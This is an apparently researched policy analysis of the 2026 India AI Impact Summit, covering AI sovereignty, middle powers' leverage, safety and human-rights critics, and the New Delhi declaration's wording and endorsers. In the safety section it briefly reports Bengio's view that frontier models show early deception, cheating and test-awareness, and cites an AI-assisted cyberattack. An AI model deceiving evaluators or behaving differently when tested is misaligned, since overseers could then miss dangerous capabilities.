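Less prominently, France, Britain and the United States also cooperate on AI through the G7 group of rich democracies. In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, called the Hiroshima process after the city where it began. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a scheme in which companies report publicly on how they follow the code, and a panel in New Delhi discussed a second version. This modest scheme lets governments compare what companies do without the kind of central authority that Kratsios objected to.

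Switzerland attended as the next host. Its priorities of prosperity and trustworthiness would let it continue India's agenda and revive some of Bletchley's. Unlike India, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, which may make it easier for China to take a larger part in the next summit.

### Two ideas of sovereignty

Many of the remaining delegations came from *middle powers*, countries with economic weight but no frontier AI industry to match America's or China's. Perrigo put Europe, Canada and India in this group and found their delegates increasingly afraid of depending on Washington. Trump had threatened to take Greenland by force and had cast doubt on the NATO alliance, and American allies were reconsidering whose technology they relied on. Delegates talked about training their own models, designing their own chips and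 moving away from Silicon Valley's software.

In a report published around the summit, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, argue that sovereignty over the full AI stack is infeasible for most countries. They propose "managed interdependence" instead. Under this approach, a government maps which parts of its AI stack depend on whom, picks the dependencies it can realistically do something about, and spreads the rest over several suppliers and partners. It also uses standards and public procurement to make sure the parts work together, so that it can replace one part without rebuilding everything.

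The report's example is India, which is deploying AI through its existing digital infrastructure and in its 22 languages without trying to build every layer itself. Several panellists in New Delhi held similar views, according to Brookings researchers, who were judging the reception of their own report.

Kratsios partly agreed with this. He called complete technological self-containment "unrealistic for any country" and spoke of "strategic autonomy", and Brookings took his language as a sign that Washington might adapt its products to local needs. But he saw autonomy as having excellent technology within a country's own borders, while under managed interdependence it means being able to cope when a supplier leaves.

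A health ministry that buys an American AI package and runs it in a data centre in its own country is sovereign from the first day, by Kratsios's definition. But it still needs the supplier for new chips, security fixes and better models, and an American official may have to approve some of those shipments. A ministry following the Brookings and CEPS approach would have asked about this dependence before signing, and might have paid more or accepted a slightly worse model to have a second supplier ready.

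The American record suggests that this precaution has some value. Kratsios reminded his audience that the previous administration's "diffusion framework", an export rule, had put India in a second tier of partners, and that Trump had repealed it. He meant this as reassurance, but it also shows how quickly a change of president can alter another country's access to chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rules changed again in November, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries. Kratsios's definition of sovereignty is a good guide to getting useful AI quickly, but it leaves out the seller's government, which can restrict access.

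### How much leverage the others have

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that the middle powers' wishes matter much. He told Perrigo that frontier systems are developed and deployed in the United States, to a small extent in China, and "basically nowhere else". An agreement on how to build such systems therefore needs only the countries that build them. Other countries have nothing the negotiation requires, so they cannot force it to happen.

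The American delegation was there partly to sell American AI. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States, and that the four largest American AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Companies spending that much need foreign customers, and foreign governments decide the terms on which they can sell. The United States offered loans, volunteers and diplomats in New Delhi because buyers have alternatives, including Chinese ones.

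Pax Silica is evidence that other governments have a second kind of leverage. The State Department conceded in November that no country could secure the foundations of advanced AI alone, Times of Oman reported. The United States needs minerals, components and factories in other countries, and a government that controls one of these can ask for something in return for access.

So far governments have mostly used this leverage individually, to get access. Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration and in the same month concluded an agreement allowing it to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That is a large concession to a small country, but a chip deal gives the buyer no say over how an American laboratory trains or tests its next model, which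 is what Leicht was discussing.

His argument mostly holds on that subject. If a single government blocked a frontier model because its developer refused outside testing, it would hurt its own users first, and the developer could keep selling elsewhere. A large group of buyers making the same demand would be much harder to ignore. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, told Perrigo that the core problem was how to give countries and companies a reason to sit down together at all. The middle powers had an opportunity to form such a group in New Delhi but did not.

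## The critics who wanted catastrophic risk addressed and those who wanted enforceable rights

On the Wednesday of the summit, Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, said that the middle powers make up the largest part of the world economy and so were not "powerless spectators". He was speaking at a day of talks on AI safety that drew around 250 officials, researchers and company representatives, according to Asianet Newsable. AI Safety Connect, which holds such meetings alongside the AI summits, organised the talks. Cyrus Hodes, one of its founders, complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the summits' titles, and he feared that the subject was disappearing from their agendas too.

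Human rights organisations, like the critics who wanted catastrophic risk addressed, thought the summit had achieved too little. But they were mainly worried about harm that governments and companies already do with AI, and they wanted laws to stop it.

### The case for a summit on catastrophic risk

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, thinks the evidence of danger has become hard to dismiss. In an interview with the AI policy publication Transformer, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Frontier models have since shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their own situation. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, its developer may miss a dangerous capability before release.

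On a panel on 20 February, Bengio said AI agents were the change since 2025 that most needed attention. People usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, so a person checks far less of what it does. He was also uneasy about agents interacting with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he argued that AI's abilities are so uneven that a system that fails at simple tasks could already be dangerous at others.

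These dangers extend beyond the developer's country. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) cites a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers were allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group using an American company's coding tool, so no single government had authority over both the user and the developer.

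A government could still impose strict rules on its own developers, but it would put itself at a disadvantage while developers elsewhere carried on as before. Companies face the same problem with their competitors. Bengio therefore thinks an international agreement is in each country's rational interest: "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa, right?" He compared it to managing nuclear risks.

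The summit series began as a place to work towards such cooperation. At Bletchley Park, the United States and China jointly acknowledged risks including loss of control. Nicolas Miailhe, the other founder of AI Safety Connect, said in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* that he worried seven chakras would dilute what Bletchley had started.

Countries that build no frontier models also have a reason to take part. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, compared AI to aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but its airport depends on safe manufacturing, maintenance and air traffic control. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, since Singapore can turn away an unsafe aircraft but not a virus designed abroad with AI.

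The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, fitted the argument to India's own priorities. It told governments that safety and strategic autonomy are inseparable, because a country that can't test foreign AI has to trust somebody else's assessment of it. Its requests included:

- a closed-door briefing for senior officials on how attackers have used advanced AI
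- national contact points for AI safety, even in countries without a safety institute
- summits more often than once a year
- joint pressure from emerging economies on foreign AI companies, including demands for testing before release

The last request is a practical answer to Anton Leicht's doubts about other countries' leverage, and the institute pointed to India's market of 900 million consumers. But it published the paper on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, which left the organisers almost no time to change the programme.

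Adam Beaumont, who directs Britain's AI Security Institute, focused on testing. His staff test models before and after release and have published Inspect, an open-source framework that others can use to do the same. He wants a wide range of independent evaluators, like the auditors who check company accounts. These evaluators would be useful even without a treaty, though someone would still have to make developers give them access.

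The weakest part of the case is the claim that this summit series is the right forum. The series has no permanent secretariat or fixed agenda, and Bengio himself expected informal coordination from New Delhi and no treaties. A governance expert who spoke anonymously to Transformer argued more modestly for keeping the series going, saying that governments will be grateful to have somewhere to meet if something bad happens by 2029.

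### India's reply

Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission told Transformer before the summit that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but that the conversations had "moved on from Bletchley Park". He accepted that there were risks but said that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". The lack of a catastrophe in that period is reassuring about the models that existed then, but it is weak evidence that more capable models will be safe.

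Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the summit's group on safe and trusted AI, gave a fuller reply in June. He told Carnegie India that existential risk was the wrong place to start in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education. He said nobody should open that conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk from AI" (transcript, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran 2026).

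Ravindran gave no source for his one-in-a-million figure, and much of his argument depends on it. If the chance is that small, a health minister should spend the time on diagnostic tools. Bengio thinks the uncertainty is a reason to prepare for every scenario scientists find plausible. The figure also covers only existential risk, so a government could accept it and still worry about an attack on its power grid.

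Ravindran also said over 60% of the summit's events and discussions contributed to safe AI. But he counted sessions on access and cross-border collaboration, so the figure doesn't measure how much attention catastrophic risk received.

A stronger reply is that frontier risks concern only a few developers, who can address them with their own governments. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative made the first part of this argument most clearly when she asked Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the other end of AI development. She thought it made no sense to talk to every country about rogue behaviour in one company's latest model. Ravindran came close to this view when he said that governments probably control access to the most capable models, so access is for countries to settle with each other.

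Velasco, however, concludes that frontier safety needs its own smaller forum. She and her co-authors proposed that leading AI countries and companies discuss advanced AI on one track, while a broader group works on using AI in the public interest. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, whose authors include Velasco and Bengio, renewed the proposal in July. The separate tracks are meant to keep wider participation from displacing work on frontier AI, as the safety critics say it did in New Delhi.

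Sam Altman of OpenAI also suggested an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that reviewed the summit. He may have had commercial reasons, but his proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies and their home governments can manage without outside help.

By June, four months after the summit, frontier risk was already a practical problem for India, which weakened the reply further. Singh and Ravindran were discussing models that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. Ravindran said people had not really expected this. He thought India could use such models to repair its own software before attackers found the flaws, and he expected the disruption to pass. But he acknowledged that India had to rely on somebody else's frontier model for this, and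 he wanted it to join the two countries that build the best ones.

### The case for enforceable rights

Amnesty International judged the summit largely by how India uses AI at home. In its *Global/India* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas accused the participants of papering over the harm. In 2024 the organisation had documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that excludes thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. It had also investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad, the state's capital.

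The Telangana case shows why these critics care about enforcement. If software wrongly removes a family from a list for subsidised food, a declaration in favour of inclusion won't restore its food. The family needs a right to an explanation and an appeal, and an official who is legally required to correct the mistake. Amnesty International wants binding rules that prohibit technologies incompatible with human rights, and a real role for the public in deciding how governments use the rest. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, a coalition of digital rights groups also complained that the summit had not properly taken up grassroots calls for transparency obligations and independent oversight.

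S. Krishnan of MeitY had told CSIS that existing law already covers many of the problems, including deepfakes, and that a data protection act would come into force over 18 months. He said India would legislate further if it had to but didn't want to rush, and he thought social media companies had a good record of complying voluntarily.

Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation objected to that data protection law in Tech Policy Press. The law gives the government an open-ended power to exempt public bodies, and transparency activists say it has weakened the right to information. If Gupta is right, Krishnan answers complaints about companies much better than complaints about the state, which runs many of the systems that worry Amnesty.

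Gupta also had a precedent for doubting non-binding texts. When India hosted the G20 group of large economies, the members adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure that included commitments on human rights and transparency. India passed its data protection law in the same period. This is only one example, but the framework did little to restrain the government that had promoted it.

On jobs, the lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Perrigo that "correct words" at the summit had fed "an insidious narrative of inevitability". Treating job losses as inevitable leaves only retraining to discuss. Unions can reasonably ask for a say in where workers are replaced if employers and AI companies are making that choice.

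Abhishek Singh, one of the organisers, wanted AI companies to share data on how people use their products so that governments could plan training. Ravindran considers job displacement a safety issue and argued that governments need this data before they can make sensible policy. Sharing it is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't help people who lose their jobs in the meantime. *India AI Summit*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, listed labour displacement in the formal and informal economies among the issues missing from the agenda.

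Part of the complaint about corporate power was that chief executives had a roundtable while labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no comparable forum, as Gupta pointed out in Tech Policy Press. He thinks this puts companies on a level with governments and lets them negotiate the rules they will have to follow. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the public events, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Words such as "growth" and "innovation" appeared throughout the agenda, while "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the main plenaries. Gupta analysed the programme before the event, so his findings don't cover what speakers said.

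Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, warned on Alondra Nelson's panel that companies were also gaining control of the vocabulary. According to Alanoca and Okolo, she thinks Altman supports "regulation" only in a cosmetic form, closer to voluntary standards than to legal duties. If she is right, even his call for an international inspectorate deserves some suspicion until he says what it could force OpenAI to do.

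### What civil society got by taking part

The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and human rights groups, spent nearly a year working with a research centre at National Law University Delhi to get a better place at the summit. They held seven events beforehand, four of them accredited by the Indian government, and helped 52 civil society leaders attend, mostly from developing regions. Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* also describes two full days of meetings in New Delhi. Close to 300 people attended the first day, and over 400 people from more than 55 countries attended the second, which the government recognised as an official satellite event.

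The organisers also contributed to two of the summit's expert groups and say they helped shape the companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. If so, this is probably the most substantial thing they obtained. But making AI work better in more languages was already a priority for India, and companies have a commercial interest in it too. So civil society could contribute where the host and the companies were willing, which is much easier than winning a limit on police surveillance.

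The same two organisations were more critical in March. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) said the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". It objected, as Nelson did, to civil society's exclusion on the leaders' day. The paper describes a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but leave them out of setting the agenda and making decisions. It also found no mechanism for checking whether governments and companies keep their promises from one summit to the next.

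The safety groups had different aims but some of the same difficulties. AI Safety Connect held one of its three events at a hotel, though it also got a ministerial panel at the main venue on the Friday. Alanoca and Okolo found that both communities were relying more on side events as the official summits narrowed their focus.

### Where the critics disagree

The two groups of critics differ most in how they see the state. The safety groups want governments to get better at testing and controlling AI, and treat the Indian government as a promising partner. The Future of Life Institute praised India for showing how its digital systems, combined with AI, could deliver "transformative services" to underserved people. Amnesty, by contrast, found that automating public services was leading to discrimination and exclusion.

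Telangana appears on both sides of this disagreement. The day after Schoof's speech, its officials opened AI Safety Connect's evening for industry. The state's IT minister said that the Global South was already writing safety standards and offered Telangana as a "regulatory co-builder", according to The Tribune's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*. Two years earlier, Amnesty had criticised the state's automated welfare system. Praise for Telangana's work on frontier safety shouldn't settle whether it is careful with its own citizens' benefits.

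They also want different people to take part. Velasco's smaller forum makes sense for discussing sensitive information about a dangerous model, but it would bring governments and AI companies together with few outsiders present, which Gupta objected to in New Delhi. Rights groups could accept the proposal more easily if it gave independent experts and affected communities some access to the core talks, though they would presumably still worry that the companies' preferred topics would dominate.

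Critics also disagreed about the declaration. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and AI safety campaigner, called its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said the most important thing was that there were any at all. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called them generic voluntary promises, which in her view can help companies avoid a stronger agreement. She took the American endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

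Hodes, another safety advocate, was less generous than Russell. He welcomed the companies' commitments on usage data and multilingual testing but told his audience, "We need more", because the commitments didn't cover how companies assess risks before deployment. The Global Network Initiative counted the multilingual work as a success, but Hodes considered it still far from the main problem.

The two agendas overlap. Bengio told Transformer that people pay too little attention to the ways AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power against their opponents. On the panel with Bengio, Nelson asked for more attention to manipulation, anxiety about jobs and the loss of personal autonomy, which could together threaten democracy. In a session that Voice&Data covered, Miailhe described India as facing both immediate harm and frontier risk. A legal duty to let independent experts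 test AI systems would help with both, although the experts would look for different things in each case.

### The questions in dispute

India, the United States and both groups of critics disagree partly about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster development. But they also make claims that the summit's documents and later events can help to test:

- What does a government commit itself to by endorsing the declaration?
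- Did the working groups produce anything that countries can use?
- Did "safe and trusted AI" include catastrophic risk, and how much of the summit dealt with it?
- Can existing laws and voluntary commitments protect people from companies and from the state?
- Can countries without their own chips get dependable access to compute, data and models?
- Do India's own models make it less reliant on American and Chinese ones?
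- How much of the promised investment has arrived, and on what terms?
- Who pays for the electricity and water that AI needs?

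## What the declaration says and what endorsing it meant

A government that endorsed the New Delhi declaration took on no legal duty and promised to do very little. The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published has fewer than 900 words, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Below the text, the ministry lists the countries and international organisations that support it as *endorsers*. News reports often call them signatories, which makes the document sound more like a treaty than it is.

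Observers disagree about what the long list of endorsers shows. Singh and colleagues say that the declaration had by far the broadest support in the summit series, and that this showed a country of the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, thinks so many governments endorsed the text because it creates no "hard expectations around testing, disclosure, or liability".

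### The seven parts and their verbs

In the preamble, endorsers say they believe AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". They also make the document's only direct promise, that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". Endorsers could probably keep that promise by sending an official to the next summit.

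Each of the seven chakras then has its own short section, with a general statement and at least one initiative from the summit. Two of the initiatives are *commons*, the summit's word for a shared online collection of tools or use cases that any country may draw on.

| Part | What endorsers agree on | What they do about the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable access to AI resources is important for all countries | "take note of" a charter on diffusion |
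| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption of AI could drive development | "take note of" a commons of use cases |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security is important, and so are voluntary measures by industry | "recognize the development of" a commons of tools and benchmarks |
| Science | Better access to research infrastructure can help scientists use AI | "take note of" a network of research institutions |
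| Access for Social Empowerment | Countries should collaborate on AI for social purposes | "take note of the development of" a platform for exchanging practices |
| Human Capital | People need skills to benefit from AI | "take note of" principles for reskilling and a playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI systems should use energy efficiently | "recognize" that a set of principles would guide them, and "take note of" a playbook |

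The declaration uses "take note of" and "recognize" six times each. "Take note of" is about the most neutral phrase diplomats have. UN members use it in resolutions for reports they neither approve nor disapprove of. "Recognize" is a little more positive, since it means accepting that something exists or matters, but it still doesn't oblige anyone to act.

All 92 endorsers of the declaration took note of the charter on diffusion, but most did not join it. According to Singh and colleagues, only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter.

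The strongest wording is in the part on efficiency, where endorsers recognize that the principles "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient AI systems. This comes close to adopting the principles, but they are voluntary, so a government that ignored them would break no promise.

The part on security is the hardest to interpret. Endorsers note that it "remains important" to understand "the potential security aspects", but do not specify which. These could include a stolen model, a chatbot that leaks medical records or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Endorsers also recognize the importance of voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Governments could claim to have such a framework whether they have strict AI laws or none.

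In the conclusion, endorsers say they remain committed to their "shared aspirations" and look forward to turning them into "concrete actions". The declaration sets no deadline or budget for these actions and does not require anyone to report on them to the next summit.

### Words that are missing

The declaration does not use the terms "risk", "frontier", "human rights" or "compute", all of which bear on the disputes in New Delhi. It also does not use "safety", "governance" or "regulation".

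A word search can mislead, because a text may cover a subject in other terms. The declaration doesn't mention climate change, but endorsers acknowledge AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. It doesn't mention jobs either, though it has a part on skills. The closest it comes to mentioning risk is the vague phrase about security. It covers the subjects of the other three words even less.

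The declaration does not use "frontier" or an equivalent term, so it does not distinguish the most capable models from a chatbot that advises farmers. It also does not mention rights of any kind, a serious omission for Amnesty International and the other groups that wanted enforceable rights.

The strangest omission is "compute", since access to it was one of India's main causes. The declaration refers instead to "AI resources", which could mean chips, money, software or trained people. "Data" and "models" don't appear either, so the declaration can hardly commit governments to sharing any of the three. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) observes that the text avoids the concentration of computing power, data and know-how in a few economies and companies.

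Some accounts credit the declaration with more than it contains. According to the Indian IT ministry's summary, which IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reproduced, endorsers stressed that AI's benefits must be "equitably shared", but the word "equitably" is not in the text. Nolan lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, and Singh and colleagues describe it as centring on "inclusive, and ethical AI governance", but none of these terms appears in it. These descriptions match the speeches and posters in New Delhi, but governments endorsed only the text.

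### How the wording was fixed

Negotiators settled the text before the summit opened. EU documents show this because the member states had to approve the declaration before the European Commission could endorse it on the Union's behalf.

The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is dated 15 January. By 10 February, less than four weeks later, the member states had a "revised" draft, which the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces in full. The draft is almost identical to the version India published on 21 February. The final text corrects two slips ("complimentarily" and "will work to fostering"), changes an American spelling to a British one and adds a comma. It also removes a placeholder for the number of countries and replaces "A, B, C" at the end with a list of names.

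A second copy, the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), has the same wording as the first and is dated 13 February. The Council then put approval of this "non-binding instrument" on the agenda for the meeting of the member states' ambassadors on 18 February, the day before the leaders' plenary.

Leaders and ministers therefore changed nothing of substance in New Delhi. This is normal, because officials usually prepare such texts in advance so that their leaders don't have to negotiate minor wording. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), for example, records that the member states approved the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before that summit began.

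But the timing affects some of the complaints about access, because anyone who wanted to change the declaration needed to reach the negotiators in January. Civil society groups objected to their exclusion on the leaders' day, when it was already too late to change it. The Future of Life Institute published its recommendations on 15 February, five days after the EU's governments had received what was in effect the final text.

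It is less clear what the negotiators argued about, because the earliest version on the EU's public record is the revised draft. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure". Its two examples are that the final text omits the word "inclusivity" and that the "AI Safety Commons" was renamed the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. The renaming had happened by 10 February, since the EU's copy uses the new name. That copy doesn't contain "inclusivity" either, so India's negotiators had already accepted a declaration without the word when Modi called for accessible and inclusive AI on 19 February.

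DGA Group doesn't identify who applied the pressure. It also reports that the EU endorsed the declaration but withheld support from some of the initiatives, which it thought duplicated UN mechanisms. If so, this shows why "take note of" is useful, since it let the EU endorse the text without backing everything in it.

### Ninety countries and two organisations

India had expected to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February but delayed it by a day. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw had more than 70 endorsers on the Friday and hoped to pass 80. According to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), the government said it delayed publication to get as many endorsers as possible. The wording had been stable for ten days, so there was little left to do except add endorsers.

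The total continued to rise after publication, which is why so many different figures are in circulation:

| Date | Countries | Organisations | Total | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | |
| 23 February | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala |
| Foreign ministry's list | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming projects in poorer countries. The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, gave the first count, and IANS reported the third. The second count matches the total in MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) and in an older copy of the list, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which is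 still on the embassy's website.

The final count is therefore 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. One essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues counts the two organisations twice by listing 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD. CEPA's "some 91 countries" similarly treats the 24 February total of 91 endorsers as a count of countries. Brookings correctly lists the United States and 91 other countries and organisations.

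The declaration's endorsers include adversaries such as Iran and Israel, and Russia and Ukraine. Russia had not joined any of the earlier declarations in the series. China did not endorse the Seoul declaration and the United States did not endorse the one from Paris, so New Delhi's was the first since Bletchley Park that both of the leading AI powers supported.

Of the 57 countries that signed the Paris statement, 50 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration (a widely used copy of the Paris list counts 58 because it includes Estonia twice). Another 40 countries, most of them developing countries, endorsed the declaration without having signed in Paris. *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, had named seven significant countries missing from the Paris list. Four of them endorsed the New Delhi declaration: Egypt, Iran, Israel and Saudi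 Arabia. Jordan, Pakistan and Turkey stayed out again, as did Argentina.

Seven countries that had supported the Paris statement did not endorse India's: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Nigeria's absence is surprising because the think tank MP-IDSA had listed it among the co-chairs of the summit's working groups.

A country may be missing from the list of endorsers because it objected to the text, its ministry was slow or it wasn't interested. Four countries joined late, which suggests that slowness explains some of the gaps. Pakistan's absence probably has more to do with its relations with India than with AI. Still, according to Singh and colleagues, more than 100 countries sent delegations, so over ten attended without endorsing the declaration.

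India's claim to have spoken for the Global South is weakest in Africa. All 27 EU member states endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. That is more than the seven that supported the Paris statement, but two of the continent's largest economies did not endorse the New Delhi declaration, and neither did the African Union Commission, which had supported the Paris one.

### Why Washington and London accepted it

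The Paris and New Delhi texts were both non-binding, and the EU approved them as such. Much of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is also written in similarly cautious language. Its endorsers "recognize the need" for dialogue and "underline the need" for reflection, and the text doesn't mention frontier AI either.

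But they took positions on several subjects that India's text avoids. They wanted AI to be "human rights based" and referred to human rights law, gender equality and consumer protection. They listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities, promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and commended the earlier summits' work on safety. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent UN scientific panel.

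Nine countries, including India, had launched a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest, including by providing compute. Italy voted for the EU to endorse the declaration but formally reserved its decision on joining the platform, because it didn't yet have enough details.

The American government gave no official reason for declining the Paris statement, as the Law Gazette, an English legal magazine, noted at the time. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* cited reports that American officials disliked the statement's references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" in his Paris speech.

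India's text removes nearly all of these obstacles. It drops the words "sustainable" and "inclusive". It also leaves out the UN's Global Dialogue, which Kratsios attacked by name in New Delhi, and refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". It treats energy as a matter of efficiency, a goal that companies with large electricity bills can support. Endorsers promise to respect national sovereignty and national laws, and they favour policy frameworks that "enable innovation".

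The wording of one passage is also close to the American position. Kratsios told the summit that frameworks that "safeguard the public interest" were necessary to earn the public's trust in AI. The declaration links trust to policy frameworks "promoting the public interest". Brookings points out that "secure" and "trustworthy" also appear in the Trump administration's AI policy. American officials would have had no trouble accepting this language, though the similarities don't prove that they wrote it.

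Kratsios could therefore reject global governance of AI on the Friday without contradicting his government's endorsement of the declaration a day later. Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may be open to cooperation as long as it is voluntary. That is reasonable, though it rests on a declaration that involved very little cooperation. On the same Friday, the American delegation also got a bilateral declaration closer to its preferences, in which the two countries favoured an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

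Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. A government spokesperson said in 2025 that the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal adequately with national security. By those standards the New Delhi declaration should have been less acceptable. It doesn't address global governance, and the closest it comes to national security is the remark about "potential security aspects".

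Britain may have liked the emphasis on "secure" AI, having renamed its own institute to emphasize security, and may have seen no reason to offend India over a text that required nothing of it. But the simplest explanation is that Britain didn't want to be separated from the United States. The Independent mentioned reports that Britain would stay out of the Paris statement after the United States had raised concerns. Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, when the United States had no such concerns. This evidence is circumstantial, since Downing Street said only that it signs what is in the national interest.

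### What the breadth is worth

India's declaration drew 33 more countries than the Paris statement, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but it contains less. Whether the wider support justified the omissions depends partly on whether they were necessary to get it. Some probably were necessary for American support. It is less obvious that India had to leave out human rights to satisfy China, because China had endorsed the Paris statement, which refers to them three times. Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia might have objected, but they hadn't signed in Paris, so it is unclear what they would have accepted.

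The strongest case for calling the declaration an achievement is diplomatic. India got rivals and enemies to support one document about AI while the United States was withdrawing from international organisations. MLex, a regulatory news service, rightly called it a "diplomatic victory". Endorsers also recognised the importance of access to the resources that would enable all countries to "develop, adopt and deploy" AI. The word "develop" matters because it goes beyond the right to buy somebody else's product. A developing country can now quote that wording to American or Chinese officials.

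The declaration does little to constrain the governments that endorsed it. In November 2026, nine months after endorsing the text, the United States tightened its rules on AI chip exports, as Johnson reported. This broke no promise, because the text recognizes that access is important but doesn't rule out limiting it. Another endorser could expand facial recognition, abolish its AI safety institute or cut its spending on digital skills and still act consistently with the declaration. The long list of endorsers is good evidence that few governments object to sharing AI's benefits, which nobody seriously doubted. It provides hardly any evidence that they agree on how to share those benefits or what to do about the dangers.

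Stuart Russell, the AI safety campaigner, hoped that countries would build on their voluntary agreements to develop binding ones, Khaleej Times reported. Treaties do sometimes begin this way, but a voluntary text needs specific content that a later one can strengthen, and the endorsers removed much of that content between Paris and New Delhi. The next hosts would have to restore human rights, the UN process and market concentration to the text before they could consider binding terms on them, and the United States might again decline to endorse it if they did.

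It would be unfair, though, to judge India's summit by a standard that none of the others met. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab, criticises the declaration for lacking enforceable safety standards and any mechanisms against bias, surveillance misuse and job displacement. It adds that the earlier summits weren't designed to produce binding rules either, and concentrated on practical results such as Britain's AI Safety Institute. A weak declaration can still accompany useful work, and in New Delhi that work was in the initiatives, which 92 endorsers had only taken note of.

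## What the seven working groups produced

The seven groups wrote voluntary principles, a guidance note and two playbooks, and they launched or proposed four shared platforms. A ministry can use the playbooks and one of the platforms, the Global AI Impact Commons, without waiting for anyone else. The other three platforms depend on what their members contribute, and each began with about 20 countries.

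In *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article for the Indian nationalist magazine *Organiser*, Kulkarni (2026) calls the documents "necessary precursors to binding agreements". The principles may prove to be that, but a playbook or an online repository was never likely to become a treaty. A fairer test is whether a civil servant in a country with little AI expertise could do anything new with them.

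### How the groups worked

Each group had an Indian co-chair, usually a senior civil servant or an academic, and one or two foreign governments as partners, thirteen in all. Five of the seven groups had a partner from the Global South. The exceptions were the science group, partnered with Canada and Singapore, and the resilience group, partnered with France.

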